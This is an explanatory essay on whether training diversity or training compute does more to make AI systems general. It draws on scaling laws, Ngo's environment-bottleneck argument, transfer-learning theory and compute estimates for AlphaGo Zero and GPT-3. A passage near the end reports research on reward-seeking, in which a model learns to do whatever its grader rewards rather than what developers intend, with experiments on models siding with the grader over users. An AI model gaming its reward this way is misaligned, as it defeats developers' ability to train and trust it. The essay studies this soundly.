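# Training diversity and training compute as causes of general ability in AI

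## What training diversity, training compute and generality mean

Modern AI systems acquire most of their abilities through training, an automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside a program until its output improves. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a training run uses, and training diversity is the number of different situations, rules, subjects and goals it covers. Generality is competence across many kinds of task, including kinds that were not in the system's training. Whether compute or diversity does more to produce generality is an open question. The answer affects whether developers who want more general systems should buy more chips or build more varied things to train on.

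IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 are near opposite ends of the range of generality. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task but was the best at very few. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on translation, trivia, arithmetic, word puzzles and dozens of other tasks, giving it written instructions and a handful of examples but no further training. It scored 71% on one trivia test, 30% on another, and 0.4% on restoring words spelled backwards. Deep Blue is an imperfect comparison because engineers wrote its chess knowledge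 by hand, but AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, was just as narrow.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining starts with a large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. It receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The loss is close to zero if that probability was high and large if it was low. The program works out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, then adjusts them all slightly. Most of the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020)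 went through 250,000 of these adjustments, each based on about half a million tokens. The model learns skills such as translation and addition without being instructed to, to the extent that they help it predict text.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts and is scored on how its actions turn out. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe the cycle for language models. The model attempts a task using a given set of actions, and a grader, usually automatic, scores the attempt. The training program then changes the parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Widely used algorithms such as GRPO have the model attempt the same task several times and learn from the differences between the scores. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from, and the compute used for those attempts is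 wasted.

### Environments, tasks and trajectories

The environment is the world a system acts in during RL, including the actions the system can take and the rules that determine what happens next. A task is a goal within an environment and a way to score success. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task.

For example, a code repository might contain a bug that makes some of its tests fail. The environment consists of the operating system, the files, and the tools for editing and running code. The task is to make the failing tests pass, and the grader runs those tests. In one trajectory, the model might open a file, search for a function, change a line, run the tests, find that two still fail, and try again until it stops and receives its score.

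A developer can add trajectories, tasks or environments independently. Running the model a hundred more times on the same bug adds trajectories, and giving it a second bug in the same repository adds a task. Adding an environment requires changing the rules, such as what the tools can do or what they report back. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) counts two environments as different only if some way of acting in them would produce different observations or feedback. Rewriting hidden code in a way that no action could detect adds no diversity, because the model's experience stays the same.

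Barber and Denain note that some developers call a single software container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection of containers and tasks, so counts of environments need careful reading. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 128 environments for software work, but they came from only 11 repositories. The rest of the variety came from differences such as the format of the testing tool's output. "Trained on thousands of environments" could describe any of three kinds of variety that the paper distinguishes: new issues in a familiar repository, changes to the tools or feedback around it, and repositories the model has never seen.

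Diversity is also different from the amount of data. A billion chess games are a lot of data but hardly diverse. Pretraining text has no agreed unit for measuring diversity, and developers mostly list their sources. GPT-3's training mix was about 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. These percentages give some idea of the text's range but don't show how many subjects or skills it contained.

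### Training compute

Compute is easier to measure. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues give the reasoning behind the usual estimate. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so prediction costs 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much, another 4. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, total compute C is therefore

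C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ operations, using a slightly more exact parameter count. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need ten years to do that many. The estimate ignores the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and usually adds less than 10%.

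RL takes somewhat more compute per token because the model has to generate its attempts before it can train on them. Generation takes another 2 operations per parameter per token, so the total is closer to 8ND, not counting the compute used by the graders and the simulated software.

The formula doesn't depend on the content of the tokens, so training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of chess notation would have taken the same amount of compute. Regulators have still used compute as a stand-in for generality. According to the law firm Freshfields, the indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act is that a "general-purpose" model generates language, or images or video from text, and was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 would meet both criteria. But the Commission exempts models trained specifically for narrow tasks even when they exceed the threshold, according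 to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Evidently the Commission did not think that compute alone makes a model general.

### Two definitions of generality

Legg and Hutter define what they call universal intelligence as a weighted sum of an agent's scores over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

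Here π is the agent and μ is a single environment, whose rewards define the agent's goal. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward stays finite. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an agent that follows this principle should do well on average, and the weighting gives such an agent a higher score.

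Deep Blue scores very low. Its V is high for chess, but chess carries little weight because it is complex, and V is low in every other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and nine times in ten repeats the action that has worked best. The crude learner ranks higher because it gains a little in a vast number of environments.

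No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The weights matter here because a large code repository takes a long program to describe, so skill at repairing it adds little to the sum, even though developers want that kind of skill.

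*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the new tasks differ from that practice. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase it by adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and, in a new situation, returns the response for the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any given video game but would have no ability to handle a different one.

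Chollet measures how far a task departs from practice by starting with the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. The measure is the extra information needed to turn that program into one that passes the test, divided by the full length of the passing program, which gives a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the shortest training program already passes, so the test requires no generalisation. This number is also uncomputable, so Chollet's practical substitute is ARC, a set of visual puzzles intended to be unlike anything a system could have practised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

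The two definitions are partly compatible. Richard Ngo, interviewed by Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, named both breadth and fast learning as ways of looking at generality, and suggested that each requires more than memorised rules of thumb. But the definitions treat diverse training very differently. On Legg and Hutter's measure, a system that has practised in ten thousand environments gets credit for all of them, so diversity raises the score almost automatically. Chollet would give no credit for tasks the system had rehearsed, so diverse training would count only if it helped the system with new ones.

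Most experiments check for this with a held-out test, which uses tasks, environments or subjects kept out of training. How hard the test is depends on what the experimenters kept out. A study by He and colleagues tested software agents on repositories absent from training, but tested web agents on new tasks within websites already seen in training. When a model is trained on text from the open web, it is hard to be sure that anything was kept out. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in. They found that this had little effect on most scores. Training on one kind of task can improve performance on another, which is called transfer, or worsen it, which is called negative transfer.

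### Why the comparison is hard

The effect of variety is hard to test on its own because adding variety usually means adding data. By C ≈ 6ND, doubling the data at the same model size doubles the compute. A developer can keep compute constant by shrinking the model as the data grows, a trade-off that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) derives directly from the formula, but then the model's size has changed too.

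Size has effects of its own, which researchers summarise in scaling laws, formulas fitted to show how error falls as compute, data or model size grows. The scaling exponent sets how fast error falls as one of these inputs grows. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for model size, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss (the measure of error) by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, provided data is not the constraint. For data, the exponent was about 0.095. The amount of data, written D, is a count of tokens and doesn't measure variety, though a larger sample of the web will normally also touch on more subjects.

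Diverse training data is often higher in quality too. OpenAI added books, Wikipedia and other curated text to GPT-3's web crawl to increase both the quality and the diversity of the training data. It also trained the model on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the crawl. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports that "diverse cross-domain high-quality data" improves how well 1.3-billion-parameter models perform tasks without being given examples, but its comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of quality.

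Data and compute are even harder to separate in RL, because the model generates its own data by attempting tasks, and every attempt uses compute. How useful that compute is depends on the supply of tasks. Once a model passes every task in its collection, further attempts all get the same score, so it has no differences to learn from.

A compute-matched experiment deals with part of this by giving every training run the same compute, so any difference in results must have another cause. He and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, twice with identical tokens and FLOP, and the two success rates ended 14 percentage points apart. This gap does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the runs differed in how they scored attempts as well as in their mix of tasks, environments and repeated attempts. A tighter experiment in the same work varied only the number of environments. Each run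 had 256,000 task-environment pairings, eight attempts per pairing and 1,000 model updates, and total tokens differed by less than 4% between runs.

Even a clean design of this kind holds only compute constant and does not account for the labour of building environments. Because compute never varies, the experiment also cannot show what more compute would have achieved. Measuring that requires the reverse comparison, with the same variety and different amounts of compute.

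"Which matters more?" can also mean two things. The first is which input accounts, on average, for more of the difference in generality across the systems people have built. The answer depends heavily on the sample. If fifty models all learned from similar web text while their compute ranged over a factor of a million, compute will appear to explain nearly all of the difference, however important training diversity is.

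On the other reading, the question is how much a developer would gain today from a little more diversity or a little more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that error falls predictably when model size and data grow together, and that returns diminish when one grows while the other is fixed. Their rule of thumb was five times the data for every eightfold increase in size. If compute and diversity complement each other in a similar way, adding the scarcer one will help more, regardless of how much each contributed in the past. A company with enormous computing clusters and forty environments might gain most from a forty-first, even if its past progress came mainly from compute. A fair comparison would also have to assume equal spending on each, since doubling the number of environments and doubling the compute may cost very different amounts.

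## Arguments and theory on whether varied training is necessary

More compute helps only if there is something useful to train on. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) argued that a shortage of suitable training environments could delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. Ngo thought AGI forecasters, who mostly looked at trends in compute and algorithms, gave environments too little weight.

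### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo set out two hypotheses. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments would push a large enough neural network towards general intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, so most training would produce only narrow skills, even if it combined many separate tasks.

Machine-learning researchers often picture training as a walk through a landscape. Each location is a possible setting of the network's parameters, and the height of the ground there is the loss, so lower is better. Training starts at a random location and takes small steps downhill. An environment produces general intelligence only if the generally intelligent settings have a lower loss than the narrow ones and a downhill route leads to them. Without such a route, the network can get stuck using specialised tricks, where every small change raises the loss,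 even though a general solution would have a lower one. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could therefore be true even if general intelligence were the best solution in most environments.

Ngo argued mainly from games. Researchers had treated chess, Go and later the strategy game StarCraft as tests of general intelligence, but programs reached expert level or better at each without being able to do anything else. Ngo's explanation was that training scores a network on a specific task, and nobody has a principled way to reward it for solving the task in a way that carries over to others. Large networks can even memorise random answers if the training rewards them for it.

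Developers can train on many tasks at once, but Ngo thought they would never cover anything close to the full range that an AGI should handle. They can also use regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. Ngo expected these techniques to help a lot, but they mostly helped networks with new examples of a familiar task, and it was unclear whether they would help with an unfamiliar one.

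The games are good evidence that a single narrow environment isn't enough. They are weaker evidence for the full hypothesis, because none of these programs trained on a wide mix of tasks. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't imply that variety is what's missing, and a developer could add a thousand environments of the wrong kind and gain very little. Ngo suggested that particular features might matter more, such as competition between many agents that keep forcing one another to improve, or simulations realistic enough to allow flexible use of tools. Ngo expected such simulations to be very difficult to build, since even the best video games were nowhere near realistic enough.

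### Evidence from human evolution

Human evolution shows that an environment nobody designed can produce general intelligence, but it gives very little information about how common such environments are. The example seems to favour easy paths, but Ngo answered that it suffers from an anthropic selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone around to observe them. If intelligence evolved on one planet in a trillion, every intelligent species would still find that its own environment had been good enough.

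Ngo listed circumstances that may have helped human intelligence evolve, including large social groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and the ability to make varied sounds. If it depended on most of them occurring together, developers may have trouble reproducing the combination, especially since biologists only partly understand human evolution.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate the effect of brainpower from that of surroundings. He imagined giving an animal species as many neurons as a human has, with a brain that stays the same size and weight and uses no energy. The animal's body would keep its present form, humans would stay away, and only the brain would evolve, for about a hundred million years. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expected that most would not get as far as advanced mathematics or scientific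 laws. Some animals are too solitary to benefit much from communication, and others have bodies that can't handle complex tools, so extra human-like intelligence would do little for them.

This resembles a compute-matched experiment, with neurons in place of FLOP and different habitats in place of different training. Nobody can run it, so its result is only Ngo's prediction. Real animals provide little evidence either. One reader pointed to elephants, which are long-lived and social, have huge brains and can manipulate objects, but never evolved human-level intelligence. Ngo replied that this was weak evidence, because if elephants had reached that level first, they would be the ones wondering why primates had not.

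Ngo also acknowledged that the selection effect weakens the thought experiment. Chimpanzees share most of their history with humans, so their chances of becoming intelligent are closely correlated with ours. Even distant species may share important features with us, such as sexual selection, which is ancient, and the limited storage capacity of DNA, which may prevent evolution from simply memorising good responses. An artificial environment would not have these features unless somebody added them.

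The researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different problem with the comparison. Language is useful only if others already speak, and there is little benefit in having the mental abilities that a technological society needs before that society exists. These chicken-and-egg problems may be why evolution took so long to produce human-like intelligence. An AI that trains on human writing avoids them, because people have already developed the language and written down much of what they know. Ngo agreed and changed the post slightly in response.

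### Replies about Go and GPT-3

One commenter, probably the essayist Gwern Branwen, replied that a shortage of training environments was not holding AI research back in 2020. The lack of a simulator had not held up work on Go. Researchers were still struggling to train a single agent on the standard set of 57 Atari games, and having 500 games would not have made that easier. Agents did poorly on Procgen even though that benchmark automatically generates as many new game levels as needed. OpenAI's Universe, a platform with a large supply of games and web tasks, had also failed for reasons other than a lack of environments. GPT-3 had finished training without using all of its text.

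Ngo answered that the post was mainly about the coming decades, and admitted that the claim was much weaker as a description of 2020. Ngo also argued that slow progress on Atari didn't settle whether a better environment would have brought AGI closer. Ngo suggested imagining that researchers suddenly received 10,000 times as much compute, along with algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, environments would become the bottleneck unless somebody worked on them first.

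The two positions are compatible. A Go researcher in 2015 who wanted to win at Go needed better algorithms and more compute, because the environment was already perfect for that purpose. But no amount of compute or further work on that environment would have produced a program that could translate French. The commenter's examples show that researchers still had more to gain from their existing environments, but not that those environments could have produced a general system.

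GPT-3 was stronger evidence against the hard paths hypothesis. OpenAI had trained it to predict text, without designing an environment to encourage general intelligence, yet it could attempt an impressive range of tasks. Shah had expected AGI later than many colleagues did because hard paths seemed plausible. After GPT-3, Shah thought it more likely that designing the environment wouldn't be very hard, and so expected AGI sooner. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

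Web text covers an enormous number of subjects, so this concession is not evidence against variety. GPT-3 showed that varied enough training data was easy to find, because people had already written it for other reasons. GPT-3 also used far more compute than earlier language models, so either variety or compute could account for much of its generality.

Ngo and Byrnes still disagreed about reasoning. Byrnes thought that transformers, the type of network used in GPT-3, could not reason properly at any size, and that a better type of network might become an AGI if trained on the same text. Ngo thought it plausible that the training was at fault. GPT-3 predicted text well but arguably could not reason, which he took as evidence that text prediction did not require much reasoning, just as Deep Blue's success showed that chess did not. He considered the evidence from GPT-3 significantly weaker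 than that from chess.

Later developments fit Ngo's side of this argument better. Developers greatly improved the reasoning of transformers, partly by adding reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to text prediction. But they also used far more compute, so this history can't show how much of the improvement came from the new kinds of training.

### *The Bitter Lesson* and *Reward is Enough*

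In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more and more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Chess programs designed around a grandmaster's understanding lost to programs that searched through huge numbers of moves. Something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in human knowledge usually helped for a while, but search and learning kept improving as computers became cheaper.

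Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" compares compute with hand-built knowledge, not with varied training, though people often cite it as a reason to put compute first. Its examples also each come from a single domain. A speech recogniser that benefited from a thousand times more computation became very good at recognising speech, but it did not gain unrelated abilities such as playing chess.

Ngo used the bitter lesson to argue that environments matter. If designers build little knowledge into a network, its knowledge has to come from training, so the choice of training becomes more important. In a 2022 interview with Filan, Ngo was very uncertain about how far this goes. Some hand-designed methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves, are extremely useful and might be very hard for a network to learn. Ngo also argued in the interview that once neural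 networks use as much compute as a human brain, or as all the brains in human history, anyone who is confident that they will not become general needs a specific reason.

*Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposes that the pursuit of reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel trying to get as much food as possible needs to see nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its supplies and deal with rival squirrels. Each ability helps it eat, so a sufficiently good learner should acquire them all without a separate goal for each. On this view, general intelligence could also come from maximising a single reward in one complex environment.

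Even a trivial reward could be enough to produce general ability if the world is complicated. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. The same agent would have no reason to learn these skills in an empty room with a box of pebbles.

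Silver and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't specify how complex an environment must be. AlphaGo Zero maximised its reward very well but learned only Go, so a Go board isn't complex enough. One could define a rich enough environment as one where getting the most reward requires general intelligence, but then the claim is close to being true by definition and doesn't help anyone choose an environment. This definition also doesn't solve Ngo's problem that training may not find a downhill route to general intelligence. Even if general intelligence were the best way to collect pebbles, training might stop at a clever way to search one beach. Silver and colleagues also offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

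Training in a single environment can still be diverse, because a world with tides, vehicles and other people contains many different situations and subgoals. The paper therefore argues that one reward can be enough, which is easy to misread as a claim that narrow training can be enough.

### A theorem on task diversity

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, defined task diversity precisely and proved how it limits error on a new task. In their setting, a model uses a set of training tasks to learn a representation, which turns raw input into a short list of useful features. Each task has its own small function that turns these features into an answer. For a new task, the model keeps the representation fixed and uses a few examples to learn only that task's function.

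Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they showed that the extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most

(1/ν) · √[(C(H) + t · C(F)) / (n · t)] + √[C(F) / m].

Here t is the number of training tasks, n is the number of examples of each, and m is the number of examples of the new task. C(H) measures the complexity of the possible representations, and C(F) the complexity of the small task functions. For many models, each is roughly the number of adjustable parameters. The diversity term ν (nu) is high if the training tasks together depend on all the features that new tasks might need, and low if one of those features hardly affects them.

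For example, suppose a model reads property listings that contain photographs, floor plans and addresses, and the two useful features are a home's size and its location. The model is trained to predict the heating bill, the cleaning time and the cost of painting, and suppose all three depend only on size. The new task is to predict the commute to the city centre, which depends only on location.

None of the training tasks use the location feature, so the model could replace it with random noise without changing its training error. A billion more listings would improve its estimates of size but would not teach it location, and neither would a hundred more tasks that depend on size, such as predicting the cost of new carpets. The representation is fixed by the time the model is given the commute task. It contains no information about location, and even unlimited examples of commutes can't add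 any. In this case ν is zero and the bound is infinite, so it offers no guarantee.

If some training tasks do depend on location, and each task uses one of the two features with equal strength, then ν is proportional to the share of tasks that use the rarer feature. The part of the error that comes from the representation falls in proportion to 1/√n, so if 1/ν is five times larger, each task needs 25 times as many examples to keep the same guarantee.

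| Share of training tasks that use location | 1/ν (up to a constant) | Examples needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1× |
| 10% | 10 | 25× |
| 1% | 100 | 2,500× |
| 0% | Infinite | No amount is enough |

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the theorem gives an upper limit on the error and the true error can be much smaller. If one task in a hundred uses location, the model gets a fiftieth of the relevant examples it would get from an even split. Simple counting suggests that 50 times as much data would make up for that, not 2,500 times. The bottom row doesn't depend on how tight the bound is, though, because the information is absent.

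The theorem also gives some support to people who favour more data and compute. Tripuraneni and colleagues showed that every example can count towards learning the representation, provided that the training tasks are diverse. An earlier bound, by Maurer and colleagues in 2016, fell as the number of training tasks grew but not as the number of examples per task grew, which suggested that a hundred times more data on the same tasks might not help with a new one. Under the newer result, processing more data from the same tasks is worthwhile when those tasks cover the features well, but it does not help a model learn a feature that is missing from them.

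*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies a similar definition to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. In the paper's analysis, when a model has unlimited data for a small number of tasks, its excess error on those tasks goes to zero, but it may gain little on new ones. In experiments, a fairly small number of training tasks was sometimes enough for transfer, which worked better when the new task was close to the old ones. A model trained only on short inputs may still fail on a long one, however many tasks it was trained on.

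Text prediction may largely avoid the missing-feature problem. Tracking sizes, locations and many other things helps a model predict the next word across the whole web. But nobody can calculate ν for web text, because that requires knowing the right features in advance.

Several other assumptions separate the theorem from modern AI. All tasks must draw on the same distribution of inputs, and the right representation must be among those the model could learn. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that training finds the best fit to the data, so they don't address Ngo's worry that training may never reach a good solution, even if one exists. Compute is not in the formula and matters only indirectly, because more examples take more compute to process and larger models usually have a higher C(H). Taken at face value, the formula implies that larger models need more data to achieve the same guarantee.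 But Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reached a given loss after fewer tokens.

### Broad competence and world models

In *General agents contain world models* (earlier titled *General agents need world models*), Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one. A world model is an agent's internal information about what is likely to happen after each action. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, contains all the information needed to simulate the environment.

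The proof includes a method for extracting the information. Suppose a robot lives in a building where pulling a certain lever opens a door 70% of the time. An experimenter has the robot pull the lever 100 times and lets it choose its goal, either that the door opens more than 50 times or that it opens 50 times or fewer. A competent robot chooses the first, which is much more likely to succeed. The experimenter then raises the threshold from 50 to 60, 70 and 80. At about 70, the robot switches to the other goal, which reveals the probability that the door will open. The experimenter can reconstruct how the whole environment works by offering similar choices about every action in every situation.

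The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. An agent that only has to achieve immediate, single-step goals need not contain a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose their actions partly at random and to settings that the agent cannot fully observe.

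The theorem is about the breadth of an agent's competence, so it does not show that general agents need varied training. It starts with an agent that is already competent and makes no assumption about how it got that way. The robot could have practised in the building for years, or an engineer could have typed in the probability for every lever. The theorem also concerns a range of goals within one environment, whereas a developer who wants a general system usually wants it to cope with new environments too.

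It seems reasonable to draw the weaker conclusion that any information in the world model has to come from training if designers don't build it in. Practice with one lever won't reveal how an unrelated lever behaves, however much compute the practice uses. But training doesn't have to include every lever, because an agent that has learned how levers generally work can make a good guess about a new one. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish how many levers the agent has to try first, because that depends on how the agent learns.

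### Selection of general strategies in reinforcement learning

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tried to explain why some traits of a model become more common during RL and others die out. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in how often a trait appears into the separate training pressures that cause it. They tested it on several models and RL set-ups.

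A simplified calculation illustrates how the variety of training could affect which strategies a model learns. Suppose a training run produces 10,000 successful attempts, split evenly among its environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can contribute to at most 1,000 successes, and training will reinforce it each time. With 1,000 environments, the same trick can contribute to at most ten. A strategy that works everywhere, such as checking an answer before submitting it, can contribute to all 10,000 in both cases. Adding environments without adding compute therefore reduces how often training can reinforce a trick that works in only one environment, but not how often it can reinforce a general strategy.

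The calculation suggests that diversity can favour generality at a given level of compute. But a strategy can be general without being a useful skill. For example, a model can succeed in every RL environment by working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whether or not it is what the developer intended. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It uses a mathematical toy model to compare reward-seeking reasoning with behaviour that earns a high reward without any thought about reward. Even if reward-seeking is rarer before training, a large enough increase in the diversity of RL can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor. Readers of the post noted that many desirable abilities, including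 arithmetic and most abstract reasoning, also work across environments, so a general strategy is not necessarily a form of reward-seeking.

The evidence that RL makes real models seek reward is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of RL and trained them on invented documents describing what its grader liked and what someone else, such as its users, liked. Versions that had undergone more RL tended to side more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared different amounts of RL, so neither tests the prediction about diversity, which would require comparing more and less varied RL with the same compute.

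### The size of the effect

Theory can identify ways diversity matters, but it doesn't give usable estimates of how much it matters. The simplified calculation above assumes that every strategy is equally easy to learn. In practice, a local trick may be so easy to learn that ten successes are enough, while a general strategy may be so hard that 10,000 are too few. The straight line in *Physics of RL* comes from a toy model, and its slope for a real language model could be very different.

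The theorem on task diversity has a similar problem. The formula given earlier leaves out constants, and one of those in Tripuraneni and colleagues' full bound on learning the representation is 4,096. If the other constants are 1 and complexity is roughly the number of parameters, bringing the main term down to 0.1 takes more than 1.6 billion training examples per parameter, whereas GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. A logarithmic factor in the bound raises the required number further.

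## Game-playing systems and language models built with similar compute

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used roughly the same amount of training compute, but AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could attempt dozens of kinds of task. This is a natural experiment, since compute happened to stay roughly constant while other factors varied. Ngo used game-playing programs to argue that narrow training produces narrow skill, and the compute figures suggest that a lack of compute was not the reason these programs were narrow.

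The comparison should also include OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training material | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.5–3.4 × 10²³, including self-play | 46 million | 29 million games of Go against itself | Go, better than any human |
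| OpenAI Five (2019) | 0.7 × 10²³ | 159 million | Dota 2 against current and past versions of itself | Dota 2 at world-champion level, with restrictions |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 0.6–2.0 × 10²³, across 12 agents | 139 million each | 971,000 human games, then games between its own versions | StarCraft II, better than 99.8% of ranked players |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia | Translation, trivia, arithmetic, word puzzles and many other text tasks, at very uneven levels |

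### Estimates of compute

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, Epoch AI, 2024) lists AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Both used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The next model of similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, didn't appear until 2020.

GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero used compute of the same order of magnitude, but estimates disagree on which used more. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much, from alexlyzhov's 2021 post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of large AI systems, puts GPT-3 8% lower, at 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations against 3.41 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates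 that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. That is about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, or half of GPT-3's total. OpenAI aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three, so these figures are too imprecise to show which system used more.

A newer table from Epoch AI seems to contradict all of them. It lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 500 times less than GPT-3. This figure probably leaves out the compute DeepMind used to generate the games. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a method that, like C ≈ 6ND, assumes learning from an example takes three times as much compute as running the network on it. The method doesn't count the compute used to produce the examples.

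AlphaGo Zero's published design makes it possible to check this. The network applied about 46.4 million parameters at each of the board's 361 points, with two operations each time, so evaluating one position took about 3.35 × 10¹⁰ operations. It evaluated up to 1,600 positions before each move, and a game lasted about 211 moves. DeepMind then updated the parameters 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions per update. The two parts of the total are therefore

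Playing: (29 × 10⁶) × 211 × 1,600 × (3.35 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Learning: (3.1 × 10⁶) × 2,048 × 3 × (3.35 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The first result is close to the older estimate, and the second is close to Epoch's newer one. It makes sense to include the compute used to play the games, because they were AlphaGo Zero's training data and DeepMind had to generate all of them, whereas GPT-3 was trained on text that people had already written.

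Still, the calculation weakens the comparison with GPT-3, because only about 0.2% of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into adjusting its parameters, whereas almost all of GPT-3's did. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are better comparisons in this respect. They didn't search through thousands of positions before acting, so learning took up a much larger share of their compute. Epoch lists OpenAI Five at 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-3's total.

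AlphaStar's total is less certain. alexlyzhov calculated 2.0 × 10²³, based on twelve agents that each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips. In a comment on the post, Robi Rahman corrected this to 6 × 10²² because alexlyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several. Epoch's table lists 1.1 × 10²³. All three figures cover all twelve agents, so each network received about a twelfth of the total.

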